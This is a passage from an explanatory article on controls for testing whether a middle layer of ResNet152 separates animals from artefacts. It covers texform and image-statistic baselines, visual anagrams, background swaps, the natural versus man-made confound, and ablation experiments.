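Even a probe that passes these tests may be detecting simple visual properties. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, recorded from a few dozen neurons at a time in early and middle visual areas of monkeys. A linear classifier could tell from these neurons whether an image showed an animal or an object, even for *texforms*, scrambled images that keep some texture and curvature but that people can't recognise. If a probe on layer 97 did as well on texforms as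 on the original photographs, the layer's division might depend only on such properties.

A test that takes less work is to train a probe on a short list of statistics for each image, such as average colour, contrast and the amount of edge in each direction. If this probe is as accurate as the one trained on layer 97, the layer 97 probe's accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes anything beyond those statistics. Repeating the clustering on greyscale images would test the effect of colour separately.

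*Visual anagrams* control for more properties at once. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, used pictures that look like an animal in one orientation and an artefact when rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot. In one experiment, people found a target 108 milliseconds faster on average when it was an animal among artefacts or an artefact among animals, even though the pictures were the same apart from rotation. Featureless silhouettes of the pictures gave no such advantage, so orientation alone doesn't explain the effect.

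For layer 97, one would train the probe on ordinary photographs and check whether its answer changes when the anagram is rotated. Rotated photographs of ordinary animals are a necessary control, because rotation itself may affect the network. ResNet152 also has to recognise both versions of the anagram at its output, or a negative result at layer 97 means little. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made by rearranging the same 16 square pieces. A supervised vision transformer recognised both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, and a SigLIP model with similar ImageNet accuracy did so in 77.8%.

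#### Background

Animals often appear on grass or in water, and artefacts indoors. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine groups, seven of animals plus vehicles and instruments. Networks trained only on the backgrounds chose the right group 40–50% of the time, against 11% by chance. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 82.3% accurate when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same group and 76.3% accurate when the backgrounds came from random groups. Both sets involve cutting and pasting, so the 6-point difference comes from the background, not the editing. This difference was measured at the output, and a middle layer may depend more on the background.

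The same kind of editing can separate the two influences at layer 97. Suppose the probe gives positive scores to animals and negative ones to artefacts, with these averages:

| | Outdoor background | Indoor background |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 |
| Teapot | −1 | −3 |

Changing the object shifts the score by 4 and changing the background shifts it by 2, so the layer would respond to both, but more to the object. If the background had the larger effect, it would be more accurate to say the layer separates outdoor scenes from indoor ones.

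#### Natural and man-made things

Boger and Firestone point out that their pictures also differ in whether the object is natural or man-made. ImageNet's animals and artefacts differ in the same way. A few ImageNet classes, such as mushrooms and volcanoes, are neither animals nor artefacts. If these fall on the animal side of the probe's boundary, the layer's division is closer to natural versus man-made than to animal versus artefact. Teddy bears are a useful opposite case, since they are artefacts that look like animals.

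#### Use

The last test removes the difference between animals and artefacts from layer 97 and lets the rest of the network run. Each block of ResNet152 adds its result to its input and passes the sum to the next block, so the removal has to apply to the sum. One removes directions until no new probe can tell animals from artefacts, then compares the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same dimension and similar variance.

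If the network uses the difference, removing it should make the network confuse animals with artefacts much more often, but should do less harm to its ability to tell dog breeds apart. One can measure breed recognition separately by comparing only the scores for the dog classes, so that a dog mistaken for a teapot doesn't count as a breed error. If both abilities fall equally, the removal has probably caused general damage. If the network still tells animals from artefacts, it must be using a nonlinear trace of the difference, because the later layers receive information about the image only through layer 97.

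Nobody seems to have published these tests for layer 97. The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that, somewhere between layers 97 and 124, ResNet152 starts to divide these ImageNet photographs into a group with more animals and a group with more artefacts.
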